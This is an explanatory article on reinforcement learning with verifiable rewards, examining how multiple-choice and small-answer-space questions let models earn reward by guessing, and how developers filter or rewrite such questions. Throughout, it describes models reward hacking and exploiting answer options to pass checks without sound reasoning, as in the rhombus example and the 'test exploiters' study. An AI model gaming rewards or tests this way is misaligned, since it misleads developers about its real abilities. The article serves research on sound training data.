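# Guessable answers and small answer spaces in verifiable-reward training data

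## How a guess earns reward

Verifiable-reward training, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), is now the standard method for training language models to reason step by step through mathematics and science problems. Developers collect questions with known answers, a model attempts them, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The training algorithm then makes matching attempts more likely and the others less likely. Because the program checks only the final answer, a model can earn the reward without solving the problem when a question has only a few possible answers, such as one of four letters, yes or no, or a small whole number.

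*REFT* (Luong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example. A question asks for the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 18 cm and 22 cm, and offers five options: 277, 266, 198, 288 and 212. The model recalled the right formula, half the product of the diagonals, but multiplied 18 by 22 and got 344 instead of 396. It halved that to 172, which is not among the options, and answered C. Option C is 198, the correct area, so the response earned a reward of 1, as it would have with flawless working. Luong and colleagues called this reward hacking, the usual term for gaining reward without doing the task. The case shows less cunning than that term suggests, because the model always ended on one of the five letters, whatever its working had produced.

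### The training loop

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the full training loop for a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each step began with 32 questions. The model in training, called the policy, wrote a group of 16 responses to each question, each with written reasoning and a final answer. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple program could extract it. The program compared this answer with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise (a separate reward covered formatting). The algorithm then updated the model's parameters. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, which amounts to more than five million graded responses.

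No part of this loop checks whether the reasoning is sound. DeepSeek-AI chose this design because its researchers had found that neural networks used as graders are vulnerable to reward hacking during large-scale training. A fixed rule is much harder to exploit with plausible prose, but it still rewards a lucky guess.

The update needs a number for each response that fixes how strongly to push it up or down. This number is the advantage. Luong and colleagues used an older algorithm that estimates it with the help of a learned value model. DeepSeek-AI used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which needs only the other responses in the group:

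advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight responses to a four-option question are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Both right responses get +1.73 even if one derived the answer and the other picked a letter. GRPO applies that number to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response, so it would reinforce the line about 344 in a response like the rhombus one along with the letter.

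If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes no reward signal to that step. *RePO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, tries to reduce this problem. Guessing changes which questions contribute no signal. When an open-ended problem is far too hard for the model, all eight responses normally fail. If the same problem has four options and the model picks at random, at least one of the eight responses will be right about 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). The group then produces an update even though no response solved the problem. Researchers disagree on whether such updates do harm or average out.

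### Routes to a lucky success

A lucky success is a correct final answer based on flawed reasoning or no reasoning, and pure chance is only one of its causes.

The simplest guess is a blind pick, which succeeds with probability 1/k when there are k equally likely options. That probability is a half for a yes-or-no question, a quarter for a question with four options, and a fifth for the rhombus question.

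A model can also exploit an answer prior, the tendency of some answers to be right more often than others. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) counted the reference answers in the training portion of MATH, a set of mathematics problems without multiple-choice options, and found that replying "2" to every problem would score 2.69%. In multiple-choice data, the letters can also carry a prior if, for example, C is correct more often than it should be. Shuffling the options easily removes this prior. *WildSci* (2026), which builds science questions from research literature, reshuffles them on every pass through the data so that the model cannot memorise positions.

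Elimination depends on what the options say. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, separate it from random guessing and trace it to weak distractors, which are options so obviously wrong that a model can discard them without knowing the subject. Sometimes a model can work out the answer from the options without seeing the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports tests on 8,128 legal multiple-choice questions that had passed a filter built with one model to catch this weakness. Other models could still pick right answers from the options alone, and the researchers found no evidence that the models were recalling the questions from their training data.

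The remaining kind is the informed guess from partial work, and the rhombus response may well be one. Of the five options, 198 is the closest to 172. A model that picks the nearest option is marked right whether it miscalculated the area or estimated it as 200 by rounding both diagonals to 20. A teacher might call the estimate good exam technique, so the line between luck and skill is blurred here, and the checker gives both the same reward. A scoring guide in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), written for auditing tests of AI agents, similarly distinguishes uninformed from semi-informed guessing. It rates a task as moderately guessable once either kind raises the expected pass rate, the share of attempts marked right, to about 10%. Blind picks alone give a four-option question an expected pass rate of 25%.

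### How much of the success is reasoned

Wang and colleagues split the probability p that a response earns the reward into two parts:

p = p_r + (1 − p_r)·p_g

Here p_r is the probability that the model reaches the right answer by reasoning, and p_g is the chance rate, the probability that it gets the right answer otherwise. The fraction of successes that come from reasoning is p_r/p.

Suppose the model can really solve a question one time in ten. With four options and blind picks, p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325. The question looks as if the model solves it a third of the time, and under a third of those successes (31%) involve solving it. If the answer is instead a whole number from 0 to 999, all equally likely, p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009, and 99% of the successes are reasoned. The same calculation for other formats, and for a harder question that the model solves one time in a hundred,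 gives:

| Answer space | Chance rate | Reasoned share, p_r = 0.1 | Reasoned share, p_r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 18% | 2% |
| Four options | 25% | 31% | 4% |
| Ten options | 10% | 53% | 9% |
| Whole number, 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 99% | 91% |

The share of successes that are luck depends on a question's difficulty as much as on its format. Even for the question with a thousand possible answers, half of the successes are luck when the model almost never solves it (p_r = 0.001).

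The formula can also be used to estimate guessing from an observed score. Wang and colleagues did this for a small untrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which scored 31.89% on AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options. If the model guesses at random on every question it doesn't solve, then the fraction it solves is p_r = (0.3189 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.149, and guesses account for 53.4% of its right answers. On two four-option sets where the model scored higher, the estimated share of right answers due to guessing falls to 30.1% and 22.8%.

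These estimates assume that p_g equals 1/k, which doesn't hold for the other routes. Guo and colleagues write the chance of a right pick after flawed reasoning as (1 − λ)·s + λ/n, where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the model's systematic pull towards the right option despite its bad reasoning. Weak distractors raise s. Suppose half of the failed attempts end in a blind pick among four options, and the other half land on the right option 50% of the time because the alternatives look implausible. The chance rate is then 0.375 instead of 0.25, and for a question with p_r = 0.1 the reasoned share drops from 31% to 23%. A wrong option that matches a common mistake can instead draw flawed reasoning towards it and push the chance rate below 1/n.

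Some studies have counted lucky successes directly, which requires judging whether the reasoning behind a right answer is flawed. Guo and colleagues had a language model make that judgement and people verify it, on 400 annotated response pairs. Lucky successes made up 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten. Blind picking alone would predict a fivefold fall, so some of these successes probably arose in other ways. In *ContextRL* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, 8.9% of the roughly 230,000 responses in one pass through the training data reached the right answer through mistaken reasoning, or about 15% of all the right answers.

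### Why developers want these questions

Exams supply many multiple-choice questions. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) started from 1.78 million questions in the internal banks of PhysicsWallah, a company that prepares students for Indian entrance exams. In subjects such as medicine or biology, few questions have a number or a formula as the answer, so multiple choice is often the only format that comes with a ready-made answer key.

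A letter is also trivial to check, unlike a free-form answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes comparing free-form answers with a reference as "simple but brittle", since a model can solve the problem and lose the reward for writing the answer in a different form. For numerical questions, Rastogi and colleagues needed three tests in sequence: an exact text match, a numerical match within about 1%, and a check for symbolic equivalence. For questions with options, their code matched labels. DeepSeek-AI left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine, and its 22,000 science questions were all multiple choice, with four to eight options. Science multiple-choice questions still make up one of the seven parts of the training blend for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, which *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*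 (2026) reuses.

Guessable answers can cause problems even before training starts, because developers often sort questions by pass rate. Rastogi and colleagues sampled four responses per question and labelled a question "learnable" if one to three were right and "challenging" if none were. A model that guesses at random among four options will get one to three right about 68% of the time, so most of the questions it can't solve would be labelled learnable.

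Developers have dealt with guessable questions in several ways. Guo and colleagues report that the developers of two reasoning models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, either discarded multiple-choice questions or rewrote them as open-ended ones. Luong and colleagues tried a simple rewrite on the question set behind the rhombus example, deleting the options so that the model has to produce the answer itself. Guo and colleagues keep the options but replace weak distractors with wrong answers the model is more likely to choose. For yes-or-no questions, a developer can require evidence that a program can test. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), for example, a model that calls a Python function buggy must supply an input on which the function fails. Wang and colleagues leave the questions as they are and change the update rule so that a rare success, which may be a guess, carries no extra weight.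 A developer can also train on the original questions unchanged, which makes sense if the guesses largely cancel out over many samples while sound reasoning accumulates.

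## The case for removing guessable questions

Removal is the simplest of these responses because it leaves the checker, the reward and the training algorithm unchanged. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on a text-and-image model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reports that some complex problems have simple, easily guessed answers, so a model can earn the reward with faulty reasoning. The Kimi team wanted to train only on questions where the checker's verdict depends on correct reasoning and not on "superficial patterns or random guess".

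The team first excluded all multiple-choice, true/false and proof-based questions. (Proofs are hard to guess, but a program that compares final answers can't check them.) It then had a model guess the answer to each general question-answering task without writing out any reasoning, and removed the questions the model got right within N attempts. The team found that N = 8 removes most of the easily exploited questions, though it gave no figures.

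Filtering by question type alone can't remove every guessable question, because an open-ended question can also have a small answer space. The question "How many distinct real roots does this fifth-degree polynomial have?" lists no options, but if the coefficients are real, the answer must be an integer from 1 to 5.

### What eight guesses catch

Suppose each guess at a question is right with probability g, independently of the others. The question survives the test only if all eight guesses are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − g)⁸:

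| Chance that one guess is right (g) | Chance that the question survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 43% |
| 0.01 | 92% |

With N = 8, the test removes nearly every question that a model guesses correctly half the time, but it weakens quickly as g falls. A question with a g of about 1/12 is as likely to stay as to be removed. One in ten four-option questions would survive blind guessing, so it makes sense to remove those by type first. Raising N would remove more questions in the middle range, but also more that are hard to guess. Removing 90% of the questions with g = 0.1 takes 22 attempts, which would also remove 20% of the questions with g = 0.01, compared with 8% at N = 8.

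The value of g depends on the model as well as the question, and the test removes fewer guessable questions when the model strongly prefers one answer. A model that always picks option C gives the same answer in all eight attempts, so the test removes only the quarter of four-option questions whose answer is C, and 75% remain instead of 10%. The remaining questions are still guessable, since another model, or the same one later in training, may favour another letter.

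The test also removes questions whose answers the model knows rather than guesses. A model that has memorised the periodic table will give the atomic number of tungsten as 74 in all eight attempts. Even if the model recalls an answer only three times in ten, the test removes the question 94% of the time. Supporters of removal can accept most of this loss, because rewarding a recalled answer gives no information about the reasoning that came before it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the open-weight model developer Reflection, describes a filter that deliberately removes any question a model can answer by reciting a memorised definition or formula.

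The choice of guessing model affects which questions are removed. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, applied the Kimi test to their mathematics data but used small models as the guessers. A small model has memorised fewer answers, so it should remove fewer questions just because it remembers the answer. It will also miss informed guesses that a larger model could make. The filter for the legal questions in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* similarly missed other models' guesses.

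A developer can make the guesser stronger by training it to find shortcuts. *SUREON* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about surgical videos, used guessers that saw only the text of each question, and first trained some of them on text from other parts of the same collection so they could learn its regularities. The guessers could consistently answer 100,532 of the 161,667 training questions (62.2%) without the video, and the study removed all of those questions. Hiding the video is a fairly clean test because the model is supposed to need it. A text-only reasoning problem has no such part to hide, so the tester can only forbid written reasoning, and a capable model can still do some of the reasoning without writing it down.

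### How guesses distort difficulty

Perhaps the most practical reason to remove guessable questions is that they distort pass rates. The Kimi team estimated a question's difficulty from the pass rate over ten answers, sampled at a fairly high temperature to make them more varied. If the model guesses at random on a four-option question, the chance that all ten answers are wrong is only 5.6%. An open-ended question that the model can solve a quarter of the time produces the same distribution of pass rates. The pass rate therefore can't distinguish a question the model can sometimes solve from one it can only guess at.

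Sampling more responses per problem doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of a pass rate that includes lucky guesses. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report, describes training with 128 responses per problem and a filter that keeps problems with pass rates between 10% and 80%. A four-option question that nobody can solve would almost always pass that filter, because random guessing would rarely produce a pass rate more than eight percentage points from 25%.

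Some filters would even concentrate guessable questions in the training data. *Act Wisely* (2026), a study of models that use tools and images, keeps a question only if eight responses include both successes and failures, which removes groups with identical rewards. If 1,000 questions were far too hard for the model, half of them open-ended and half with four options, this filter would keep about 450 of the four-option questions and essentially none of the open-ended ones.

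A filter that selects questions with a middling pass rate has a similar bias. In *CasePlay* (2026), a training method for medical reasoning, a proposer writes multiple-choice questions from case reports and a reasoner answers them. One part of the proposer's reward is highest when the reasoner is right half the time. With four options, a reasoner that guesses whenever it is stuck reaches 50% by solving a third of its attempts, and with two options it can reach 50% by guessing every time. *CasePlay* also rewards the proposer for plausible wrong options, which should limit the effect.

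Developers who select hard problems by how often a model solves them can wrongly keep unsolvable multiple-choice questions or wrongly discard hard ones. *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) improved its results significantly by restricting later training to problems that the model solved in at most 6 of 16 attempts. An unsolvable four-option question would pass that filter 92% of the time through guessing. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reserved a final stage of training for about 13,000 problems that the model solved fewer than 4 times in 64. Guessing on the same four-option question would average 16 right answers in 64, so this filter would almost certainly exclude it, although it is as hard as anything in the set. Both projects had already removed their multiple-choice questions, so neither filter was applied to them.

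A developer could keep the questions and subtract the expected guesses, as Wang and colleagues did for whole test sets, but this works less well for single questions. With ten samples, the corrected estimate for an unsolvable four-option question has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish it from a question that the model occasionally solves. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) recommends that developers who publish difficulty estimates also state the model, the sampling protocol, the checker, the number of responses, the temperature, the range of pass rates and the date. The size of the answer space would also be useful, because without it readers can't tell whether a pass rate of 25% is what guessing would produce.

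### What developers remove

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, prepared two versions of a large mathematics collection. The looser one was for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. For reinforcement learning, they used a stricter version that left out multiple-choice, yes/no and true/false questions, because a model is likely to pick the right answer to these without accurate reasoning. The split is sensible, since a guessable answer does little harm when the model is copying a full solution. *Big-Math* (2025), a dataset paper from the same project, identifies such questions with pattern searches and a language model.

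Reflection's rule is the broadest of those described here. Besides multiple-choice and yes/no questions, the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists questions whose wording supplies a few candidate answers, and quantities that can take only a few values, such as the rank of a matrix. It also lists questions with unusually common answers, such as 0, 1 or π, and questions that accidentally reveal their answers. Reflection argues that such questions not only produce occasional false rewards but also teach a model to guess within its reasoning instead of deriving the answer, and that this keeps longer reasoning from helping.

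Other papers, including *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), *Magistral* (2025) and *MindGPT-4ov* (2025), rewrite the same questions and then use them. *Vero* (2026), a recipe for training models to reason about images, keeps multiple-choice questions as they are. The data-curation section of *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) has no rule for multiple-choice questions, though it excludes open-ended requests that lack a unique final answer.

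| Source | Date | Treatment of guessable questions | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi k1.5* | January 2025 | Removes multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, and others that a model guesses within 8 attempts | Right answers can come from wrong reasoning |
| Xiang and colleagues | January 2025 | Remove multiple-choice, yes/no and true/false questions from the reinforcement learning data | A model can pick the right answer without accurate reasoning |
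| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | March 2025 | Removes multiple-choice and proof questions | Hard to grade by rule |
| Chen and colleagues | May 2025 | Remove multiple-choice and true/false questions | No separate reason |
| *AM-Thinking-v1* | May 2025 | Rewrites multiple-choice questions as fill-in-the-blank | Unsuitable, but too numerous to discard |
| *Magistral* | June 2025 | Rewrites multiple-choice questions without options | More robust checking and greater difficulty |
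| *MindGPT-4ov* | December 2025 | Rewrites multiple-choice questions as fill-in-the-blank | Reward hacking |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | February 2026 | No rule in the data-curation section | None |
| *Vero* | April 2026 | Keeps multiple-choice questions and grades the letter | None for keeping them |
| Microsoft AI | June 2026 | Rewrites multiple-choice questions, drops those it can't convert, and keeps a small fraction | Guessing makes the reward unreliable; the fraction keeps the format familiar |
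| Muennighoff and colleagues | August 2026 | Remove problems that small models guess within 8 attempts | Guessability |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | November 2026 | Removes multiple-choice and yes/no questions, quantities with few possible values, and very common answers | The model learns to guess instead of deriving |

Ten of the twelve remove or rewrite at least some guessable questions, but this is weaker support for the guessing argument than it seems, because guessing is not always the reason. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* cites difficulty of grading. A program can easily check a letter, so the difficulty probably lies in how the source data record the answers. *Vero* had to convert entries such as "a) 67.37", "Option (C)" and "3." into single capital letters before its checker could use them. A developer with plenty of other mathematics problems might drop multiple-choice questions to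 avoid that work.

Good results from a filtered dataset also don't show how much worse a model would have done with the guessable questions left in. Chen and colleagues trained two models on about 49,000 filtered problems, which raised the models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by 14.6 and 17.2 percentage points. But besides multiple-choice questions, the filters removed proofs, multi-part questions, very short prompts and problems that another model could answer with little reasoning, so the gains can't be credited to removing multiple-choice questions alone. They do show that a developer can do without such questions in mathematics.

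### What removal costs

Removing multiple-choice questions is most clearly harmful in subjects such as medicine, law and much of biology, where a developer may have nothing to replace them with. A strict rule would also have removed every science question from DeepSeek-R1's training data.

It is hard to tell from the finished datasets how much removal has narrowed their range of subjects. Reflection's final pool was 65% mathematics, 17% physics, 11% chemistry and only 4% biology, which is consistent with narrowing. But Microsoft AI's mix was similar, at 58.5% mathematics and 1.9% biology, even though it rewrote multiple-choice questions where it could. Both companies wanted short answers that a program or a language model could grade, which favours mathematics regardless of how multiple-choice questions are handled.

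Removing guessable questions also discards problems that people wrote and checked. Microsoft AI's collection had more than five million problems, of which 10.6% began as multiple choice, so discarding that format would have removed over half a million. In Xiang and colleagues' collection, the strict filter cut the total from 1,060,362 problems to 733,692. NuminaMath, which draws heavily on school exercises and competitions, lost 49% of its remaining problems, while the machine-generated OpenMathInstruct-2 lost 17%. OpenMathInstruct-2's share of the collection therefore rose from 57% to 68%. Guessable formats account for only part of this change, because the filter also removed proofs, multi-part questions and near-duplicates.

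Some of the removed questions are harder than their format suggests. "Is 2⁶¹ − 1 prime?" has a one-word answer, but being sure of it takes real work. Reflection's rule removes that question along with the trivial ones, as well as every matrix-rank problem, however difficult the matrix. Applied strictly, such rules leave a model with little practice at deciding whether a claim is true, as opposed to calculating a value.

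Supporters of removal can reply that developers already throw away most of their data. Mistral started *Magistral* with 699,000 mathematics problems. Format checks left 501,000, and difficulty filters then left 38,000, or about 5% of the original set, so a few more deletions may seem minor. Wrongly deleting a good question also loses only that question, whereas keeping a guessable one can produce false rewards every time it comes up in training. This argument is strong for mathematics, where replacements are plentiful. Reflection had a model design graduate courses in 38 areas of mathematics and then write questions that combine their concepts, each with an answer that a program can check. That approach helps much less in subjects whose questions seldom have answers a program can check.

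*AM-Thinking-v1* classes multiple-choice mathematics questions as unsuitable for training, along with proofs and questions with several parts. Its developers deleted the proofs and multi-part questions, but rewrote the multiple-choice questions because there were so many of them.

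## The case for rewriting them as open-ended questions

If a developer deletes a question's answer options, the model can no longer be right by picking a letter, and the problem and its known answer stay in the training data. Luong and colleagues tested this in 2024, after finding responses like the rhombus one. They trained two open models with about seven billion parameters each, Galactica and CodeLLAMA, on MathQA, a set of math word problems with five options. For each model, they compared a version trained only to imitate worked solutions with one that did so for a few passes and then switched to reinforcement learning. They then repeated the comparison on MathQA without the options, where the model has to give a number.

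| Model | Answer format | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | Five options | 58.07% | 58.13% | +0.06 |
| CodeLLAMA | Five options | 56.01% | 60.13% | +4.12 |
| Galactica | Number | 40.08% | 45.23% | +5.15 |
| CodeLLAMA | Number | 37.32% | 42.24% | +4.92 |

Luong and colleagues concluded that reward hacking had spoiled the training on multiple-choice questions, but the evidence for this comes almost entirely from Galactica. CodeLLAMA gained less with options than on the numeric version, but guessing would produce about that difference even if the training had worked equally well. A model that guesses among five options when it can't solve a question already gets a fifth of those questions right, so learning to solve another 1% of the questions raises its score by only 0.8 points. Dividing CodeLLAMA's 4.12-point gain by 0.8 gives 5.15,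 slightly more than it gained on the numeric version. Galactica's gain with options stays near zero after the same correction. The standard error of each score is about 1.2 points, so the difference between Galactica's two gains is probably real, but it comes from a single model.

The two versions differed in more than their answer options. The multiple-choice version had 14,862 training questions with natural-language solutions, and the numeric version had 8,955. Imitation lasted up to five passes for the multiple-choice version and up to ten for the numeric one, so reinforcement learning started from different points.

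Another result from the same experiments makes the guessing explanation less certain. Luong and colleagues also tried self-training, in which a model samples 100 solutions to each question, keeps up to ten with the right final answer, and learns to imitate them alongside the original solutions. This method also keeps solutions that reach the right answer by luck, yet it raised Galactica to 60.75% on the multiple-choice version, compared with 58.13% for reinforcement learning. Perhaps lucky solutions do little harm when mixed with sound ones, but more when reinforcement learning rewards them repeatedly over 300 passes.

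The form of the reasoning also mattered. When the models reasoned by writing Python programs, reinforcement learning improved their multiple-choice scores by 5.86 and 7.04 points. Luong and colleagues suggest that programs are less affected because they are more rigorous. A program that multiplies 18 by 22 always gets 396, so it could not have made the error in the rhombus response.

### Rewriting with a language model

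Many questions need rewording as well as the deletion of their options, and developers with large collections use a language model for this. *Big-Math* found 117,018 multiple-choice problems in the mathematics collections it drew on, and used Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, to rewrite them in four steps:

1. The model extracts the mathematical concept, the given quantities and the goal. It also plans how to remove the options and what form the answer should take, such as a volume in cm³.
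2. It writes an open-ended question from that plan.
3. It judges the new question. It checks whether the wording still limits the answer to a few possibilities, whether any information has changed or disappeared, whether the answer format is clear, and whether the question makes sense without the original options.
4. It verifies that all the expected parts, such as the answer format, are present.

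One of the successful examples started as "What is the sum of the prime factors of 2010?" with the options 67, 75, 77, 201 and 210. The new version asks for the sum as a single integer, which is 77. The rewrite loses little because the original question didn't depend on its options.

One problem that the model failed to make open-ended defines y₁ = (x₁ + ax₂)/(1 + a) and y₂ = (x₂ + ax₁)/(1 + a), where x₁ and x₂ are different positive numbers and a lies between 0 and 1. The task is to decide whether x₁x₂ is greater than, equal to or less than y₁y₂. The model's rewrite called for an answer of ">", "<" or "=", and the judging step rejected it because those are still three options.

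A better rewrite would ask for the difference y₁y₂ − x₁x₂, which equals a(x₁ − x₂)²/(1 + a)². This is always positive, so it answers the original question, and a model is very unlikely to guess the expression. But the original answer key contains only a letter, so someone would have to derive and check the new answer. Making a question harder to guess can therefore leave the developer without the ready-made answer that made the question attractive.

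Of the 117,018 problems, 88,983 passed the judging and verification steps. *Big-Math* then had two Llama models attempt each one, and kept only those that at least one model solved at least once and that the smaller model didn't solve every time. This left 48,698, and filters for duplicates and other faults reduced them to 47,010, or 40% of the original set. When neither model reached the reference answer, there was no easy way to tell whether the question was hard or badly rewritten, so the filter discarded all such questions. The share recovered was 63% for a set of American competition problems but only 36% for Chinese school exams, probably in part because the smaller model solved many of the school questions every time.

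Rewriting can also turn one question into several. *FEVO* (Pang, Ouyang et al., 2025), a Baidu project on financial reasoning, used DeepSeek-R1 to write several open-ended questions from one exam item, each built around a different option. Suppose an item asks which of four transactions would raise a company's current ratio (its current assets divided by its current liabilities). Each transaction could become a separate question. If the new question only asks whether the ratio goes up or down, the model being trained can guess the answer half the time. Asking for the new ratio fixes that but requires figures that the original item may not contain. The answer key also identifies only the right option, so the rewriting model may have to supply the answers for the others.

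Pang and colleagues filtered the rewritten questions for clarity, checkable answers, solvability and completeness, which left 32,000. Reinforcement learning on these questions alone improved Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on all six of their financial tests. Its score on accountancy exam questions rose from 51.2% to 63.0%, although its score on a general mathematics test fell from 81.0% to 74.8%. So rewritten questions can teach a model something useful, but without a run on the original questions, we can't tell whether rewriting helped.

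### What models gain from seeing the options

Rewriting a four-option question as an open-ended one removes the one-in-four chance of a lucky guess, along with any other help a model gets from seeing the options. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks both with and without options. They define exploitation as any gain beyond what blind guessing on the unsolved questions would add. For example, a model that solves half of the open-ended questions would average 62.5% with four options if it guessed blindly on the rest. If it scores 85% instead, its exploitation is 22.5 percentage points, and it is finding the right option for 70% of the questions it can't solve without options.

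Nearly every model beat the blind-pick prediction. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and reasoning models gained even more. Working out an approximate answer and choosing the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

Some of the help models get from multiple-choice options comes from the options' wording. Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance when it saw the options but not the question. On this test, reasoning models scored an average of 12.6 points higher than other models. Their lead shrank to 5.3 points when the researchers replaced one option, sometimes the correct one, with a statement that no other option is right.

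More and harder options didn't reliably stop models from answering correctly without seeing the question. Raman and colleagues compared MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with four options, with MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten. After adjusting for the number of options, most models did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU when given only the options. But reasoning models still did better on MMLU-Pro this way than other models did on MMLU. Ten options may therefore not be enough to prevent shortcuts when training reasoning models.

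The gap of 30 to 40 points is likely an overestimate of what the options contribute, because fixed rules graded the open-ended answers and could reject correct ones. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) graded answers with a language model instead and found a smaller gap. On problems from the mathematics and engineering parts of SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, removing the options lowered the score of OpenAI's o3 from 69.10% to 57.19%, and that of Qwen3-235B from 69.33% to 53.74%. With ten options per question, blind guessing would account for only about four or five points of each drop, leaving about 8 points for o3 and 11 for Qwen3-235B that it doesn't explain.

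Aggarwal and colleagues describe a problem about group representations on which Qwen3-235B worked backwards from the options, deriving conditions that the right answer had to meet. Without the options, it made a false assumption and missed a valid case. Working backwards is often sound. For example, substituting four candidate roots into an equation proves which one is right. But an engineer who needs the root of an equation doesn't usually have four candidates to test. Rewriting questions as open-ended therefore makes sense even when the model never guesses, because it rewards only methods that work without options.

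### Questions that can't be rewritten

Some multiple-choice questions have no definite answer without their options, such as "Which of the following statements about mitochondria is false?" Raman and colleagues removed questions with phrases such as "which of the following", and questions that stop in mid-sentence, such as "While training the rats, the trainers have to be". This left about 63% of one collection, even though it had already been filtered for open-ended use, and 59% of MMLU-Pro (7,130 of 12,032 questions). They used simple text searches, which also removed questions that a small edit would have saved. For example, "Which of the following is the capital of Australia?" could become "What is the capital of Australia?"

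Some questions remain after the search but still can't be graded. One legal question in the study is whether a state court should look to federal or state law to decide the effect of a judgment. Each option combines an answer with a reason, so two options can have the same answer, state law, and differ only in the reason. A program can't easily grade the reason, and if the question requires only the answer, the model has a 50% chance of guessing it.

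*Nemotron-CrossThink* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA study on training beyond mathematics, discarded questions that were incomplete without their options. It also removed open-ended questions whose reference answer was longer than ten words, because a fixed rule can't reliably check a long answer. That limit favours names, terms and quantities over explanations. In law and medicine, where removing multiple-choice questions does the most harm, rewriting under such a limit would save mainly the factual questions.

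Options can also determine which answer is correct. "What should a doctor do first for a patient with chest pain?" might have one right answer among four listed actions, but several defensible ones when the model can propose any action. If the reference answer is an electrocardiogram and the model reasonably suggests checking vital signs, it receives no reward.

*Big-Math*'s judging step checks whether the rewrite changed the question's meaning, but the same Llama model wrote the rewrite, so the model may miss its own misreading. The later test, in which models attempt the question, catches rewrites that no longer match their reference answers. It is much less likely to catch a question with several good answers, because the question passes if a single attempt matches the reference. In training, the checker would then mark the other good answers wrong.

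### Checking an open-ended answer

Rewriting the questions as open-ended means giving up the easy check of comparing letters. Akter and colleagues required an exact text match, which they acknowledge can reject correct answers. If the reference is "(A) Sky is blue" and the model answers "(A) the sky is generally blue most times", it gets no reward. In one test they kept the options and varied only how the model had to answer. Asking for the letter alone gave an average score of 54.50%, and requiring the option's text as well gave 53.30%.

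When the checker rejects a right answer because of how the model wrote it, the update makes the sound reasoning behind that answer less likely. Suppose two of eight responses to a question are right, but the checker accepts only one. Under GRPO, the accepted response gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other right response gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones.

Even software built for mathematics makes such mistakes. Aggarwal and colleagues found that a widely used rule-based checker, math-verify, failed to recognise that −4ni and −4in are the same expression. It also rejected a correct formula that used m instead of n as the index of a product.

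Pang and colleagues applied fixed rules first and used a language model only when the rules rejected a long answer. This recovers some correct answers with modest extra computation, since the model doesn't have to read every answer. But a language model can also accept a wrong answer, which reintroduces false rewards. DeepSeek-AI avoided neural graders in training for a similar reason.

### Training with and without options

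Akter and colleagues tested rewriting by training Qwen2.5-7B twice on a mixture of mathematics and general questions, once with the multiple-choice questions unchanged and once with their options removed. Removing the options raised the average score over seven benchmarks from 55.66% to 56.87%. The two mathematics benchmarks gained an average of 2.30 points and the five general ones an average of 0.78, even though the mathematics training questions were open-ended in both runs.

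This is weak evidence for rewriting. In the same study, giving more weight to general questions raised the average to 58.12%, a gain twice as large. Each version had only one training run, so a difference of 1.21 points could also be partly luck. However, most of the general benchmarks were multiple choice, and training without options didn't hurt the model on them.

Aggarwal and colleagues, most of them at Meta, went further and built a training set, the Principia Collection, in which every answer is an equation, inequality, interval, set, matrix or piecewise function. They took 9,573 topics from standard classifications of mathematics and physics and had the open model GPT-OSS-120B write 40 problems for each, rather than converting existing questions. The model revised problems that mainly tested recall, and filters removed problems that were incomplete, contained several questions or gave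 away the answer. GPT-OSS-120B then attempted each problem eight times, and the developers kept the problem only if at least five answers were equivalent, using the agreed answer as the reference. That left 248,748 problems. Some reference answers are probably wrong, since a model can make the same mistake five times.

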